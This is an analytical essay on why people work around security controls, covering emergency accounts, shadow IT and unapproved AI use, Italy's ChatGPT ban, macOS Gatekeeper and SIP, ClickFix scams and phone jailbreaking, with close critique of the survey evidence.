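A mistake in a cloud service's sign-in rules, or a failure of the service that checks logins, can lock out every administrator at once, including the one who could correct it. Microsoft's documentation for Entra ID, its login service for organisations, therefore recommends keeping at least two emergency accounts that permanently hold the highest administrative role and don't depend on one person's phone. It also advises exempting at least one from the organisation's own sign-in rules, triggering an alert whenever anyone uses the accounts, and testing them at least every 90 days. Amazon's security guidance for its cloud also calls for an emergency route that administrators monitor and test in advance.

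These are the ready-made accounts that Brucker and Petritsch wanted to replace, and they grant far more access than any one emergency requires. But they are easy to supervise. An organisation that tests two accounts four times a year and has one real emergency will see nine sign-ins, and can investigate each one thoroughly. Supervision becomes harder if an administrator starts using an emergency account because the normal approval takes too long. Colleagues get used to the alerts, and because the account isn't assigned to one person, its log may not identify who signed in.

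### Relieving the pressure or replacing the control

An override can relieve the pressure to disable a control or borrow a login only if using it is quicker. Some evidence suggests that the Norwegian overrides relieved that pressure. In the survey of 395 health workers, 26.5% said that missing access had prevented them from doing tasks. Hystad asked a panel of Sørlandet staff, who could all use the general override, to rank their main problems with access, and too little access was not among them. He suggests that the override explains this, but the panel was small and the two groups answered different questions.

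The panel members complained instead that they had to use the override too often, that it took too many keystrokes, and that it made them feel mistrusted and watched. An override used once a year can be slow and a little intimidating, since that discourages casual use. But if a secretary needs it twice a week, it uses up her compliance budget like any other burdensome rule.

The ordinary rules control less as more access goes through the override. In central Norway they still decided 83% of record openings. For genetic reports in Porto they decided perhaps 29%, so the main control on most readers was the warning and the weekly email to their superiors. This may be acceptable if superiors read the emails. If they don't, the hospital in effect has a default-allow system with an extra click, which would be hard to tell from the written policy because it still names 11 authorised doctors.

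Managers also need to correct the rules that cause the overrides before staff lose patience. At Sørlandet, the record software could not fit its rules to every user's work, and staff found the frequent overrides cumbersome, so the hospital gave them wider access than it had originally wanted.

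## Shadow IT, unapproved AI tools and the effect of bans

Shadow IT is hardware, software or services that people use for work without their organisation's approval, such as a personal cloud account that holds company files. Unlike an override, it takes the work out of a system that records what staff do. It is usually a workaround, because the employer's controls keep running but don't cover the personal account.

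An employer that lets staff use only approved tools has a default-deny rule, but often nothing enforces it. Unlike an administrator who knows that SELinux has just blocked her website, an employee who opens an unapproved chatbot in her browser may find that it works, and may never have read the rule she is breaking.

### Unmet need, convenience and evasion

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats shadow IT mainly as a sign of unmet need. Its 2023 guidance, *Shadow IT*, lists common causes, including a lack of storage space, the absence of an approved video service or an approved way to share files with an outside partner, and a slow process for requesting these things. In each case the employer has not provided something the job requires, as with the interns who used coffee-shop wi-fi because they had no network accounts.

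Other people have an approved tool but find a different one easier. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* quotes the NCSC as saying it may feel natural to stick with an AI service familiar from one's personal life. A smaller group wants to avoid the control itself. An employee might move a conversation to a private messaging app to keep it out of the company's archive. The NCSC says that people rarely use shadow IT maliciously and that some staff don't realise they are creating a risk, but its guidance gives no figures for either claim.

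The same act can have any of these motives. A developer who rents a cloud server on her own credit card may have asked for one and never received it, or wanted to avoid a long form, or wanted to hide the project. Providing servers would solve the first problem and shortening the form would solve the second, but neither would stop someone who wanted to hide the project.

The NCSC advises organisations to avoid unnecessary restrictions, answer requests quickly, and bring useful unapproved services under their control. It also advises against blaming staff, because blame would lead their colleagues to hide their own unapproved tools. Deterrence theory predicts that punishment would reduce shadow IT. Both could be right, since punishment might stop some people using unapproved tools and make the rest more secretive.

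### What employees say about AI tools

The largest academic survey of the subject is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, which partly funded it. It covers 48,340 people in 47 countries, including 32,352 employees, who answered online between November 2024 and January 2025. Almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and a similar share had uploaded sensitive company information to public AI tools. Most of those who used AI at work used free public tools, not ones their employer provided. A search found no 2026 edition.

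Two in five employees said their organisation had a policy on generative AI, fewer than the number who admitted breaking a policy. The two questions may not have been put to exactly the same people. Some of those who admitted breaking a policy may also have been thinking of general rules on confidential data, or of a rule they assumed existed.

The results also depend on whether "rarely" counts as breaking the rules. When the researchers asked students how often they had used AI in ways that contravened policies or guidelines, 41% answered "never", 20% "rarely", and 39% "sometimes" or more often. The researchers therefore report that 59% had broken the rules, but the figure would be 39% if they left out "rarely". The study's combined measure of inappropriate and complacent use by employees also includes anyone who answered "rarely".

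On that combined measure, employees with AI training did worse than those without it (63% against 46%), and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often people used AI. This is some evidence against the theory that people break rules because they lack knowledge. But the measure includes relying on AI output without checking it, which may not break any rule, and trained staff may be better at recognising their own lapses. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that some groups formed habits before their employers wrote any guidelines, or feel that their expertise entitles them to decide for themselves.

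### Why the percentages are unreliable

Self-reports can understate unapproved use because people fear punishment, forget, or don't know that a tool is unapproved. They can overstate it if people misunderstand the policy, or if a survey counts a single use two years ago the same as daily use. People who join online survey panels may also use AI more than average.

Asking people about their colleagues avoids some of the fear of admitting their own use, but several people can report the same colleague. In the Melbourne study, three in five employees had seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately. Among students, 56% admitted inappropriate use and 84% had seen or heard of it. The gap doesn't prove that many students lied about themselves. If one student in a class of ten openly breaks a rule, 10% of the class can admit it and the other 90% can report seeing it.

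Companies that sell AI or security products publish many of the newest figures. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the NCSC cited Microsoft research in September 2026 which found that 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved. Microsoft sells an AI assistant to employers, so it benefits if the finding persuades them to provide one. The 71% also isn't comparable with the Melbourne study's "almost half", because an employee whose employer has no AI policy can use an unapproved tool without breaking one.

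A vendor's choice of sample can limit a survey's result as much as its commercial interest can. SMBtech's *Shadow AI* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 office workers in four countries, conducted for the software company PagerDuty. The survey covered only companies with revenue of at least $500 million and excluded people in IT and technology roles. It therefore provides little evidence about small firms, or about programmers, who are probably among the heaviest users. In the Melbourne study, the IT, media and finance industries had the highest rates of AI use at work, at 72% to 85%.

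Academic surveys have weaknesses too, including small samples. *Beliefs about Cybersecurity Rules and Passwords* (Koppel, Blythe and colleagues, 2016) compared 15 security professionals with 13 general users. It reports that 87% of the professionals (13 people) and 46% of the users (six people) found login rules generally sensible. If one more user had agreed, the users' share would have risen by almost eight percentage points. Even if the 13 users had been a random sample, a result of 46% would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 23% to 71%.

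The respondents weren't a random sample. The researchers recruited professionals at security meetings, while the general users were mostly students, some of whom had worked in IT security. The two groups also read different introductions to the question about frustration. The professionals read that "many of us" are frustrated by rules with little security benefit, while the users read that "some of us" are frustrated by rules that appear restrictive.

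Koppel and colleagues conclude that there is "widespread disappointment" with security policies and that both groups expressed significant frustration. But they also write that respondents were generally "not that frustrated", and nobody in either group chose the highest rating for frustration. They call the study preliminary and warn about its size.

The written comments are more useful than the percentages. A single comment is enough to show that a problem exists, though not how common it is. One person reported that new employees can wait a week for all the access they need. Another described people who shared passwords because they didn't want to ask how to give a colleague access to a calendar.

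A very large sample reduces only random error. In a simple random sample of 32,352 people, chance alone would shift a result of 50% by about half a percentage point. But if a tenth of the respondents hid what they did, the error would be far larger, and surveying more people wouldn't reduce it.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A sudden ban lets researchers observe people's behaviour instead of asking them about it. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, responded to those concerns. Other European Union countries had no such ban, so researchers could use them to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it.

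Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied about 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. They attributed the drop to developers spending those days finding ways round the ban.

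The 50% refers to a fall in the chance that a user published a finished version of some software on a given day. That chance averaged 2.4%, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and their total activity on GitHub didn't clearly change.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) has since replaced that paper. It used data on more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison, and found no significant change in overall output. Italian users became less likely to close issues (reported bugs or tasks), but less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. The ChatGPT of 2023 may have often given them faulty code that they couldn't easily correct, or it may have distracted them.

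*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the ban, found that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in one comparison over a short period. The studies used different samples and measures of output, so the ban's effect on developers remains uncertain. The claim that it halved their output shouldn't be repeated, because its authors have withdrawn the paper and replaced it with one that doesn't find this.

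The evidence that people looked for ways round the ban is more consistent. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated they would have been without it. Google scales its search figures relative to each country's busiest day, so the 52 points are not a share of all searches. The increase faded over the next three days. According to *Beyond Code*, searches rose during the ban and returned to their earlier level when it ended, which strengthens the case that the ban caused the increase.

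A search shows that someone was interested in getting round the ban, but not that they succeeded. The increase may have faded because people had found a VPN or had given up. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore also counted users of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of people using Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, was about 9% higher over the week than expected without the ban. Ordinary Tor use didn't clearly rise. The data don't show which of these people went on to use ChatGPT, or how many of them were developers.

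Circumvention also makes it harder to measure what a ban costs. If a share s of users keep their access and lose nothing, then

measured fall = (1 − s) × fall among people who lost access

None of the studies could observe who got round the ban. If a quarter of Italian developers had kept using ChatGPT (an invented figure), a measured fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of 11.6% among the rest.

Many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on their own devices and networks, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, so people may have got round the ban mainly on private devices at home. A national ban could therefore increase shadow IT by leading people to do on a personal laptop what they used to do at work.

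### Company bans and approved alternatives

DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* reports that about one in four organisations initially banned generative AI. DNV, which sells security services, argues that banning AI without providing a substitute drives staff to unapproved tools. Samsung introduced both a ban and a substitute. According to press reports, it barred staff from using generative AI on company devices in 2023, after engineers had put confidential code into ChatGPT. Later that year it announced its own model, which employees were already using. The sequence shows that a ban can be a temporary measure. Samsung would have needed to count unapproved use at each stage to find out whether staff obeyed the ban, or whether the new model drew them away from ChatGPT.

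The NCSC doubts that bans work. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* explains that staff often turn to unapproved AI because the approved tools don't meet their needs, or because policies are unclear or too strict. Infosecurity Magazine quotes NCSC official David Chismon as saying that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". Blocking known AI services is a default-allow control, so staff can move to a service the company hasn't heard of. A company could instead block every website it hasn't approved, but this would cause false denials in many kinds of work unrelated to AI.

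If the effort theories are right, an approved tool will reduce unapproved use when it is about as good as the unapproved one and as quick to reach. The evidence is mostly indirect. Thomson Reuters cites an analysis by Onspring, a software vendor, which found that training run jointly by IT, legal and security staff was more effective than a policy from the IT department alone, particularly when employees also had approved tools that met the same need. Because this analysis comes from a vendor, it is a reason to test the idea but not strong support for it.

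Other surveys suggest that approving a tool isn't always enough. *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* (Milburn, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 people by the security company BlackFog, in which about 34% used free versions of AI tools that their company had approved. Some may have had no paid account, while others may have preferred an account their employer couldn't see. Paying for accounts would help only the first group.

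Curiosity may also lead employees to try unapproved AI tools even when their employer provides an approved one. Sallmann's *How Aussie workers are using AI to get ahead* describes a Google survey of more than 1,000 Australian employees, in which more than half of those who bypassed company policy did so to experiment with AI tools. However, Google sells AI tools to employers, so it has an interest in presenting rule-breaking as curiosity that its products can satisfy.

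While Italy's ban on ChatGPT was in force, developers there could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, but VPN searches rose anyway. This is weak evidence that having a substitute doesn't stop people getting round a ban, because many of the people searching probably weren't developers and had no use for Copilot.

A company could test whether an approved tool reduces the use of unapproved ones by giving it to some randomly chosen departments a few months before the others, and counting how many people in each group use unapproved tools. Suppose each group has 1,000 staff, 400 of whom use unapproved tools at the start. If the number falls to 200 in the departments with the approved tool and to 350 in the others, the tool accounts for a reduction of about 150. Looking only at the departments with the tool, before and after, would put the reduction at 200. The company's network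 records would miss anyone who had switched to a personal phone, so the company would also need to survey both groups anonymously, using the same questions.

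## Gatekeeper and System Integrity Protection on the Mac

An employee who moves her work to a personal laptop avoids her employer's controls, but the laptop's operating system has its own. Apple lets Mac owners run any software, but over the years it has made some of it slower to open. These changes are a rough natural experiment in what people do when an override takes more effort.

### What the two controls refuse

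Gatekeeper checks software that a user downloads from outside Apple's App Store. According to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*, Gatekeeper verifies that the software comes from an identified developer, that Apple has notarised it, and that nobody has altered it. A cryptographic signature identifies the developer. Notarisation, which Apple introduced in 2018, is an automated scan for known malware. If an app fails these checks, macOS by default refuses to open it. If it passes, macOS still asks the user to confirm the first opening, in case she thought the file was a document.

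System Integrity Protection (SIP), which Apple introduced in 2015, protects macOS itself. Before then, an installer with the administrator's password could change any file on the Mac. Apple's *About System Integrity Protection on your Mac* explains that only processes with Apple's signature and a special permission may now modify the system's folders and pre-installed apps. Other software can still write to places such as the Applications folder. SIP also stops programs from inserting code into Apple's running processes.

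SIP uses mandatory access control, like SELinux. SELinux's standard policy leaves administrators largely unconfined, but according to Apple's *System Integrity Protection*, macOS applies SIP to every process, including those with administrative privileges.

### A few clicks or a restart

Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* describes how to override Gatekeeper. After trying to open the app, the user goes to the Privacy & Security page in System Settings, clicks "Open Anyway" and confirms. macOS saves an exception for that app and keeps checking others. An employer that manages the Mac can remove this option.

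To turn off SIP, the user has to restart the Mac in Recovery mode, a separate environment for repairs, then change the setting and restart again. According to Apple's older developer guide, the setting survives a reinstallation of the operating system and covers the whole machine. A user who turns SIP off to alter one Apple program therefore exposes the others too. In *Disabling and Enabling System Integrity Protection*, Apple tells developers to turn it off only temporarily, to test drivers and other low-level code. Turning SIP back on also requires Recovery mode, so some people probably put it off.

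The restart may also protect people from scammers. A scammer can use a web page to guide someone through a few clicks, but the page disappears when the Mac restarts.

### Who overrides them

Many people override Gatekeeper to run free software whose authors haven't had it notarised. Notarisation requires membership of Apple's developer programme, which costs $99 a year, and a volunteer who gives away a small tool may not want to pay. If 2,000 people download the tool and each spends two minutes on the override, they spend about 67 hours in total to save the author $99. They also take on the risk that the tool is malicious. Suppliers who tell customers to disable SELinux similarly shift work and risk onto them.

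Gatekeeper also blocks some apps that Apple has notarised. Tsai (2024), in *Sequoia Removes Gatekeeper Contextual Menu Override*, reported that a significant number of his customers encountered a bug in which macOS described his notarised apps as damaged. The quick override that Apple offered at the time never worked for apps wrongly blocked in this way.

People turn SIP off for more specialised reasons. The window manager yabai needs SIP partly disabled for some features because it inserts code into the Apple program that runs the Dock. iMore says that many developers and some users disabled SIP in its early days because it broke apps that modified system files, but that most apps now use other methods. Dell even published instructions for turning SIP off for its own Mac security products, while noting that customers who approved the products' extensions by hand didn't need to.

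Some audio programs and hardware drivers have relied on kernel extensions, which run inside the core of the operating system. Apple requires an administrator's approval, a restart and a lower start-up security setting before these extensions can run. It also offers developers DriverKit, which lets them write many drivers without kernel extensions.

*Unable to disable SIP on macOS 27 Beta 1*, a June 2026 thread on the Apple Developer Forums, suggests that a narrower permission can remove the need to disable SIP. A developer of security software complained that his team could no longer disable SIP on its test virtual machines. Kevin Elliott, an Apple engineer, replied that if Apple had already granted the team the relevant permission, the team could sign its test versions with it and leave SIP on. DriverKit goes further by giving every team a development-only permission, which Elliott said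 had "completely eliminated" the problem for drivers. He gave no figures, but the result would fit the effort theories.

### The end of the Control-click override

Until 2024, users could get past Gatekeeper more quickly by holding down the Control key while clicking the app, choosing Open from a menu and clicking Open again. MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Makes It Harder to Override Gatekeeper Security* (2024) reported on 6 August that Apple had confirmed removing this shortcut from Sequoia, that year's version of macOS. In the first test version, users who had approved one app in System Settings could still use the shortcut for later ones, but Apple then removed that option too.

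Tsai collected the reactions. Jason Snell, an Apple journalist, objected to a process of nearly half a dozen steps and accused the company of trying to "poison" apps that weren't notarised. John Gruber, who also writes about Apple, asked where the attacks were that would justify it. Arin Waichulis described attacks of this kind, in which malware was disguised as popular apps such as Notion and Slack. The installation screen told victims to use the override Apple itself provided, which was to right-click the app and open it.

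Tsai replied that he didn't understand how a harder override would help someone already fooled by a fake app. Some victims might give up or become suspicious on the way to System Settings, but a victim who is sure the app is genuine can still follow six steps instead of two. None of these writers had figures on how many people stopped.

Apple also weakened the setting that turned Gatekeeper off altogether. The Eclectic Light Company's *Can you disable Gatekeeper and XProtect?* (2026) explains that before Sequoia, macOS still ran the checks after a user turned them off, but ignored the results. The setting now only lets the user allow apps from any source.

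The Eclectic Light Company's *How can you run code that hasn’t been notarised?* (2026) tested what this permits, using three altered apps on a recent version of macOS. An app with a broken signature and an app with no signature would not run under any setting. A third app had a valid signature that identified no recognised developer. When it was downloaded, macOS refused to open it by default but opened it after a warning under the broadest setting. The system's log showed that Gatekeeper's check and a malware scan had both run first. Apple still says in its documentation that users can disable Gatekeeper completely, but in these tests the broadest setting removed only the notarisation requirement and kept the scan. A user who chooses that setting now loses less protection than she would have before 2024.

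The tests also show one reason it is hard to count Macs with Gatekeeper off. With the wider setting on, one of Apple's status commands reported that Gatekeeper's assessments were disabled, while another reported that malware scans were enabled. A survey that relied on the first command would count these Macs as unprotected. Figures from companies that manage Macs for employers would be biased differently, because those employers can block the overrides that people use at home.

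### Homebrew stops helping

Homebrew is a free package manager, a program that installs and updates other software through typed commands. It used to offer an option to install apps without the quarantine mark, a label on downloaded files that prompts Gatekeeper to check them. In November 2025, Homebrew (2025) deprecated the option, saying it "does not wish to easily provide circumvention to macOS security features". It also announced that in September 2026 it would disable every app in its main catalogue that failed Gatekeeper's checks. In June, Homebrew (2026) said the plan was still on track.

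Homebrew has moved in the opposite direction from cPanel, which requires its customers to disable SELinux. Homebrew's decision puts pressure on developers to sign their apps, since unsigned apps will lose a convenient route to users. Users who depend on an app whose author won't pay can still download it themselves and approve it in System Settings, but Homebrew will no longer update it for them. One user who had relied on the old option complained online that his only remaining choice was to turn Gatekeeper off for the whole machine, which would be a broader override than the one Homebrew had removed.

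### From fake apps to pasted commands

Scammers also get malware onto Macs by persuading owners to run the commands themselves. In an attack known as ClickFix, a website promises to fix a real or invented problem and tells the visitor to copy an unreadable command into Terminal, the Mac's app for typed commands. The command downloads the malware. Because the victim never double-clicks a downloaded app, she may never see Gatekeeper's warning.

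Objective-See, a site about Mac security, describes a campaign from February 2026 in which a sponsored search result led people to a public page made with an AI chatbot. The page had instructions to paste a command that installed data-stealing software. More than 15,000 people had viewed it, though this doesn't show how many followed the instructions. Another page in the campaign posed as Apple's support team.

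Apple responded in March 2026 with macOS 26.4, which can block a suspicious paste into Terminal. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* says the alert appears when someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal pastes a command copied from a source such as a website, chat agent or email. The user can still choose "Paste Anyway". If macOS recognises known malware in the command, it shows a firmer alert, and Apple doesn't mention a "Paste Anyway" button for that one.

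The paste check is a default-allow control, because refusing every command that Apple hadn't approved would make Terminal useless to developers. Snell's *Apple escalates macOS defenses while honoring its open nature*, based on a conversation with Apple's security team, reports that macOS is more lenient when it finds developer tools on the machine. This keeps people who paste commands all day from seeing the alert so often that they become habituated to it.

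People also have legitimate reasons to paste commands they don't understand. The Eclectic Light Company's *ClickFix* page criticizes Apple itself for now sending users to Terminal, and describes this as practice for these attacks.

### Whether the harm fell or moved

Snell says that notarisation led scammers to coach people past Gatekeeper's warnings, and that Apple then made the warnings so hard to override that most scammers switched to other methods, generally involving Terminal. If he is right, the harder override reduced the use of one method but encouraged another.

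The net effect is hard to measure because scammers can switch methods. In an invented example, 1,000 people reach a scammer's page. Fifty would complete the old Control-click override, but only 10 would complete the longer route through System Settings, so the scammer gives up on fake apps and asks visitors to paste a command, which 30 of them do. Someone counting only infections through Gatekeeper's override would see them fall from 50 to none, but total infections fall only to 30. If 60 people pasted the command, total infections would rise to 60.

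The timing complicates the claim that Apple's change pushed scammers towards Terminal. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) dates ClickFix on Windows to early 2024, before Apple had announced the end of the Control-click override. It dates the first report on Macs to December 2025, although the security company CrowdStrike had described a similar campaign against Macs in August 2025. Scammers might therefore have brought the method to the Mac even without Apple's change.

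Snell also wonders whether scammers are getting desperate if they have to rely on long strings of pasted text. This is doubtful, because they use the same method on Windows, which doesn't have Gatekeeper. Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning* cites the security company ESET, which found that ClickFix activity rose by more than 500% in the first half of 2025 and ranked second only to phishing. ESET's figure is not specific to Macs and measures activity, not victims, but a method that spread so quickly was presumably working.

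Infection rates by method on Macs and Windows computers, before and after Sequoia's release in September 2024, would be much better evidence. If ClickFix grew faster on Macs than on Windows over the months after the release, the harder override probably shifted some attacks to ClickFix. If total infections on Macs still fell relative to Windows, the change was probably worthwhile.

Apple can also limit what malware reaches after a user has been tricked into running it. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a researcher who found that macOS 27 blocks access to the data folders of some apps. Terminal could no longer open the folder where Firefox keeps a user's profile, including any saved passwords. A pasted command that tried to copy that folder might fail even if the victim had clicked through every warning. The block could also wrongly stop people who use Terminal to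 back up their browser data.

### A switch that only turned off

Smart App Control in Windows 11 blocks apps that Microsoft considers untrusted. For years, a user who turned it off could not turn it back on without resetting or reinstalling Windows. According to Neowin's *This Windows 11 feature no longer requires clean-installing the system*, the reasoning was that nobody could consider a computer safe once it had run without the protection.

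This made the override a problem only for users who later wanted the protection back. Smart App Control could not exempt a single app, so a user with one wrongly blocked app had to turn off the whole control. Owners of a handheld games console found that the control was blocking the software that managed the console's hardware. In *smart control*, didwania (2026) complained that Microsoft's support staff had turned the feature off so that he could reinstall Windows from Microsoft's own website, and that he could no longer turn it back on.

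Suppose that each year 5% of the users who still have such a control on turn it off because of a false denial. If they could restore it only by reinstalling, and none did, about 19% of machines would be unprotected after four years. If they could all turn it back on and did so after a week, only about 0.1% would be unprotected at any time. If half of them forgot to, about 10% would be unprotected after four years. A reversible switch might also tempt more people to turn the control off, which would reduce the benefit.

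Microsoft has since changed Smart App Control so that users can turn it on or off at any time in the Windows Security settings. Microsoft told Windows Latest that it was acting on feedback (*Smart App Control finally lets you turn it off*, 2025), and Topedia's *Smart App Control in Windows 11 can now be re-enabled without reinstalling* dates the general change to the April 2026 update. Apple was making its Gatekeeper override slower in the same period, but a Mac user who approves one app keeps Gatekeeper's checks on all the others.

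## Jailbreaking, rooting and sideloading phones

Phones are more restrictive than Macs by default. In most countries, an iPhone owner can't run software that Apple hasn't approved without breaking the phone's security, while an Android owner can usually allow unapproved software by changing a setting. This difference is shrinking because European law has made Apple loosen its rule and Google has begun to tighten its own.

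### What each practice removes

Jailbreaking means removing Apple's restrictions from an iPhone. The phone normally runs only programs with a signature that Apple accepts. It also keeps each app in a sandbox, which stops the app from reading other apps' data or altering the system. A jailbreak uses a security flaw to bypass some of these checks, which weakens the phone's protection against every program, including those the owner doesn't trust.

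Rooting means gaining the rights of root, the administrator account on Linux. Android is built on Linux but doesn't give the phone's owner access to this account. Some manufacturers let owners unlock the phone's start-up software, which makes rooting possible without a security flaw. There is then no guarantee that the phone's operating system is the one the manufacturer supplied. An app with root rights can read a banking app's files, and rooting tools usually loosen Android's SELinux rules.

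Sideloading means installing an app from outside the official store. The app stays in its sandbox and still needs permission to use the camera or read the contacts, but the owner loses the store's review of the app. Android has long permitted sideloading, so an owner who does it there isn't circumventing anything.

### How many people do it, and why

A search found no Apple count of jailbroken iPhones and no academic study tracking their share over time. In 2009 Jay Freeman, who ran Cydia, the main source of software for jailbroken iPhones, said that about a tenth of iPhone and iPod touch owners had installed it. He had a reason to give a high figure, and his total would include people who later restored Apple's software. Security companies now report jailbreaks on well under 1% of the phones they monitor, but many of the monitored phones are work phones, whose users could lose access to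 their email if they jailbroke them. The share has probably fallen a long way, but these figures aren't reliable enough to measure how far.

Evidence on motives is just as thin, and much of it comes from campaigners. In a legal filing to the US Copyright Office, the digital rights group EFF (2015) said it spoke for people who wanted to run lawfully obtained software they chose and remove software they didn't want. EFF had no reason to mention piracy there, but piracy was also a motive. Until the end of 2012, owners of jailbroken iPhones could use an app called Installous to get free copies of paid apps.

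Some owners want apps that a government has banned. In 2017 Apple removed many VPN apps from its Chinese store, and iPhone owners there had no other official source. No one knows how many people jailbreak for each of these reasons.

### Better phones or harder jailbreaks

One explanation for the decline in jailbreaking is that Apple added the features people jailbroke their phones to get. The first iPhone, in 2007, had no app store, so jailbreaking was the only way to add programs. Apple opened its store in 2008, then added copy and paste in 2009, home-screen backgrounds in 2010 and support for other companies' keyboards in 2014.

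The rival explanation is that jailbreaking became harder. At times in 2010 and 2011, an owner could jailbreak her phone by visiting a website. A criminal's website could have used the same flaws to take over the phone, so Apple fixed them. By 2015 researchers also had a strong reason not to publish such flaws for free, because a broker was publicly offering a million dollars for a way to break into an iPhone remotely.

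Both changes happened over the same years, so the decline alone doesn't show how much each contributed. A better test became possible in 2019, when a researcher disclosed a flaw in the permanent start-up code of iPhones released between 2011 and 2017. Apple couldn't fix it with an update, so those models stayed open to jailbreaking while newer ones did not. If difficulty had been the main obstacle, jailbreaking should have risen on the older models and stayed higher than on the newer ones, whereas if people had lost interest, it should hardly have changed. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

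Many banking and payment apps on Android now will not run on a rooted phone, so an owner may decide against rooting even if it is easy and she still wants the features. All three explanations fit the effort theories.

Fear of the law is a less likely cause of the decline, because jailbreaking a phone has been legal in the United States since 2010 and seems to have become rarer over that time.

### Worms, stolen accounts and infection rates

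In November 2009 a worm, a program that copies itself between devices, spread among jailbroken iPhones in Australia. Their owners had installed a program for logging in to the phone remotely and had not changed its default password. The worm replaced the phone's background with a picture of the singer Rick Astley. Later that month, a second worm used the same weakness to steal data and send customers of a Dutch bank to a fake website.

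The password was the same on every iPhone, but it did little harm on an ordinary one because nobody could log in remotely. Jailbreaking made it dangerous, and owners who didn't know it existed had no reason to change it. Changing it protected a phone from both worms, so much of the harm came from owners leaving it unchanged after the jailbreak.

In 2015 the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that malware hidden in add-ons for jailbroken iPhones had stolen more than 225,000 Apple accounts. The thieves used the accounts to let other people download paid apps for free. Without the number of jailbroken phones at the time, the figure doesn't show the rate of theft.

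Recent evidence on sideloading has the same weakness. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, a post on Google's developer blog, wrote that the company had found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play, its official store. He didn't say whether this compares apps, installations or infected phones. Even if it compares rates of malicious installations, the risk depends on the rate for Google Play. At 90 times that rate, sideloading would bring malware about once in 11,000 installations if the Google Play rate were one in a million, and about once in 111 if it were one in 10,000.

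The ratio also combines very different sources. Sideloading includes installing apps from F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of open-source apps, and from a link in a scammer's text message, so an average may not describe either. Google's security reports from the late 2010s were more useful because they gave rates. Google found harmful apps on well under 1% of phones that used only Google Play, and several times as often on phones that also had apps from elsewhere. A search found no newer rates of this kind.

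### Exemptions from US copyright law

An iPhone's operating system is a copyrighted work, and section 1201 of US copyright law forbids circumventing the technical locks on such works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

The first DMCA exemption for jailbreaking phones came in July 2010. Under the ruling, as quoted in Techdirt's *Surprising New DMCA Exceptions* (2010), changes made only to let a phone work with an unapproved, independently created app are fair use, which copyright law permits.

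Project DISCO's *Interoperability and the Copyright Office's Section 1201 Report* explains that section 1201 already let people make and supply tools for getting programs to work together but, on the Register's reading, didn't let consumers use them. She found it difficult to imagine that Congress had wanted this, and the exemption resolved the problem. The Register used the same reasoning in 2012 and 2015. By 2015 the exemption covered tablets as well as phones and let owners run lawfully obtained apps or remove unwanted software, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office issues DMCA exemptions for automotive software, jailbreaking smart TVs* (2015).

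The exemption protects the owner from one legal claim, but Apple doesn't have to help her. The day after someone publishes a jailbreak, Apple can repair the flaw it depends on. The right to jailbreak therefore became harder to use as iPhones became more secure.

The exemptions now in force last until October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* lists a notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October 2026 as the latest step in the next round. The Office said when it opened the proceeding that any exemptions the Librarian of Congress renews would run until October 2030.

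### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) went further by requiring the largest platform companies, known as gatekeepers, to open their systems to competitors. Since March 2024, iPhone owners in the EU have been able to install apps from stores other than Apple's, and Apple later let approved developers offer apps on their own websites. Apple challenged its gatekeeper status in court and lost in July 2026, as Euronews' *Apple loses challenge over EU app store rules* (2026) reported.

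The change lets owners sideload some apps but doesn't replace jailbreaking. Every app still has to pass notarisation, which on iPhones includes automated checks and human review. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* states that a notarised app can't read data outside its own area or direct users to lower the phone's security. A program that redesigns the whole home screen would still need a jailbreak.

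Few people use the new stores. In *Apple's new iOS terms in the EU are live*, Baksheev says they account for "well under 1%" of iOS app distribution. He runs one of them, so he has little reason to understate their share, but he gives no source and doesn't say whether he means the EU or the world. One store, Setapp Mobile, closed in February 2026, and its owner blamed Apple's complex and changing terms.

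The alternative stores' low share might mean that most people are happy with Apple's store, or that Apple's terms kept developers out of the others. Under the terms Apple introduced in 2024, a developer paid €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million. A large publisher whose game had three million first annual installations and €2 million in sales would have owed €1 million. Since 1 October 2026 Apple has instead charged 5% of digital sales outside its store, which would be €100,000 for the same game. If the alternative stores' share now grows, the old fee was probably part of the reason it was so small.

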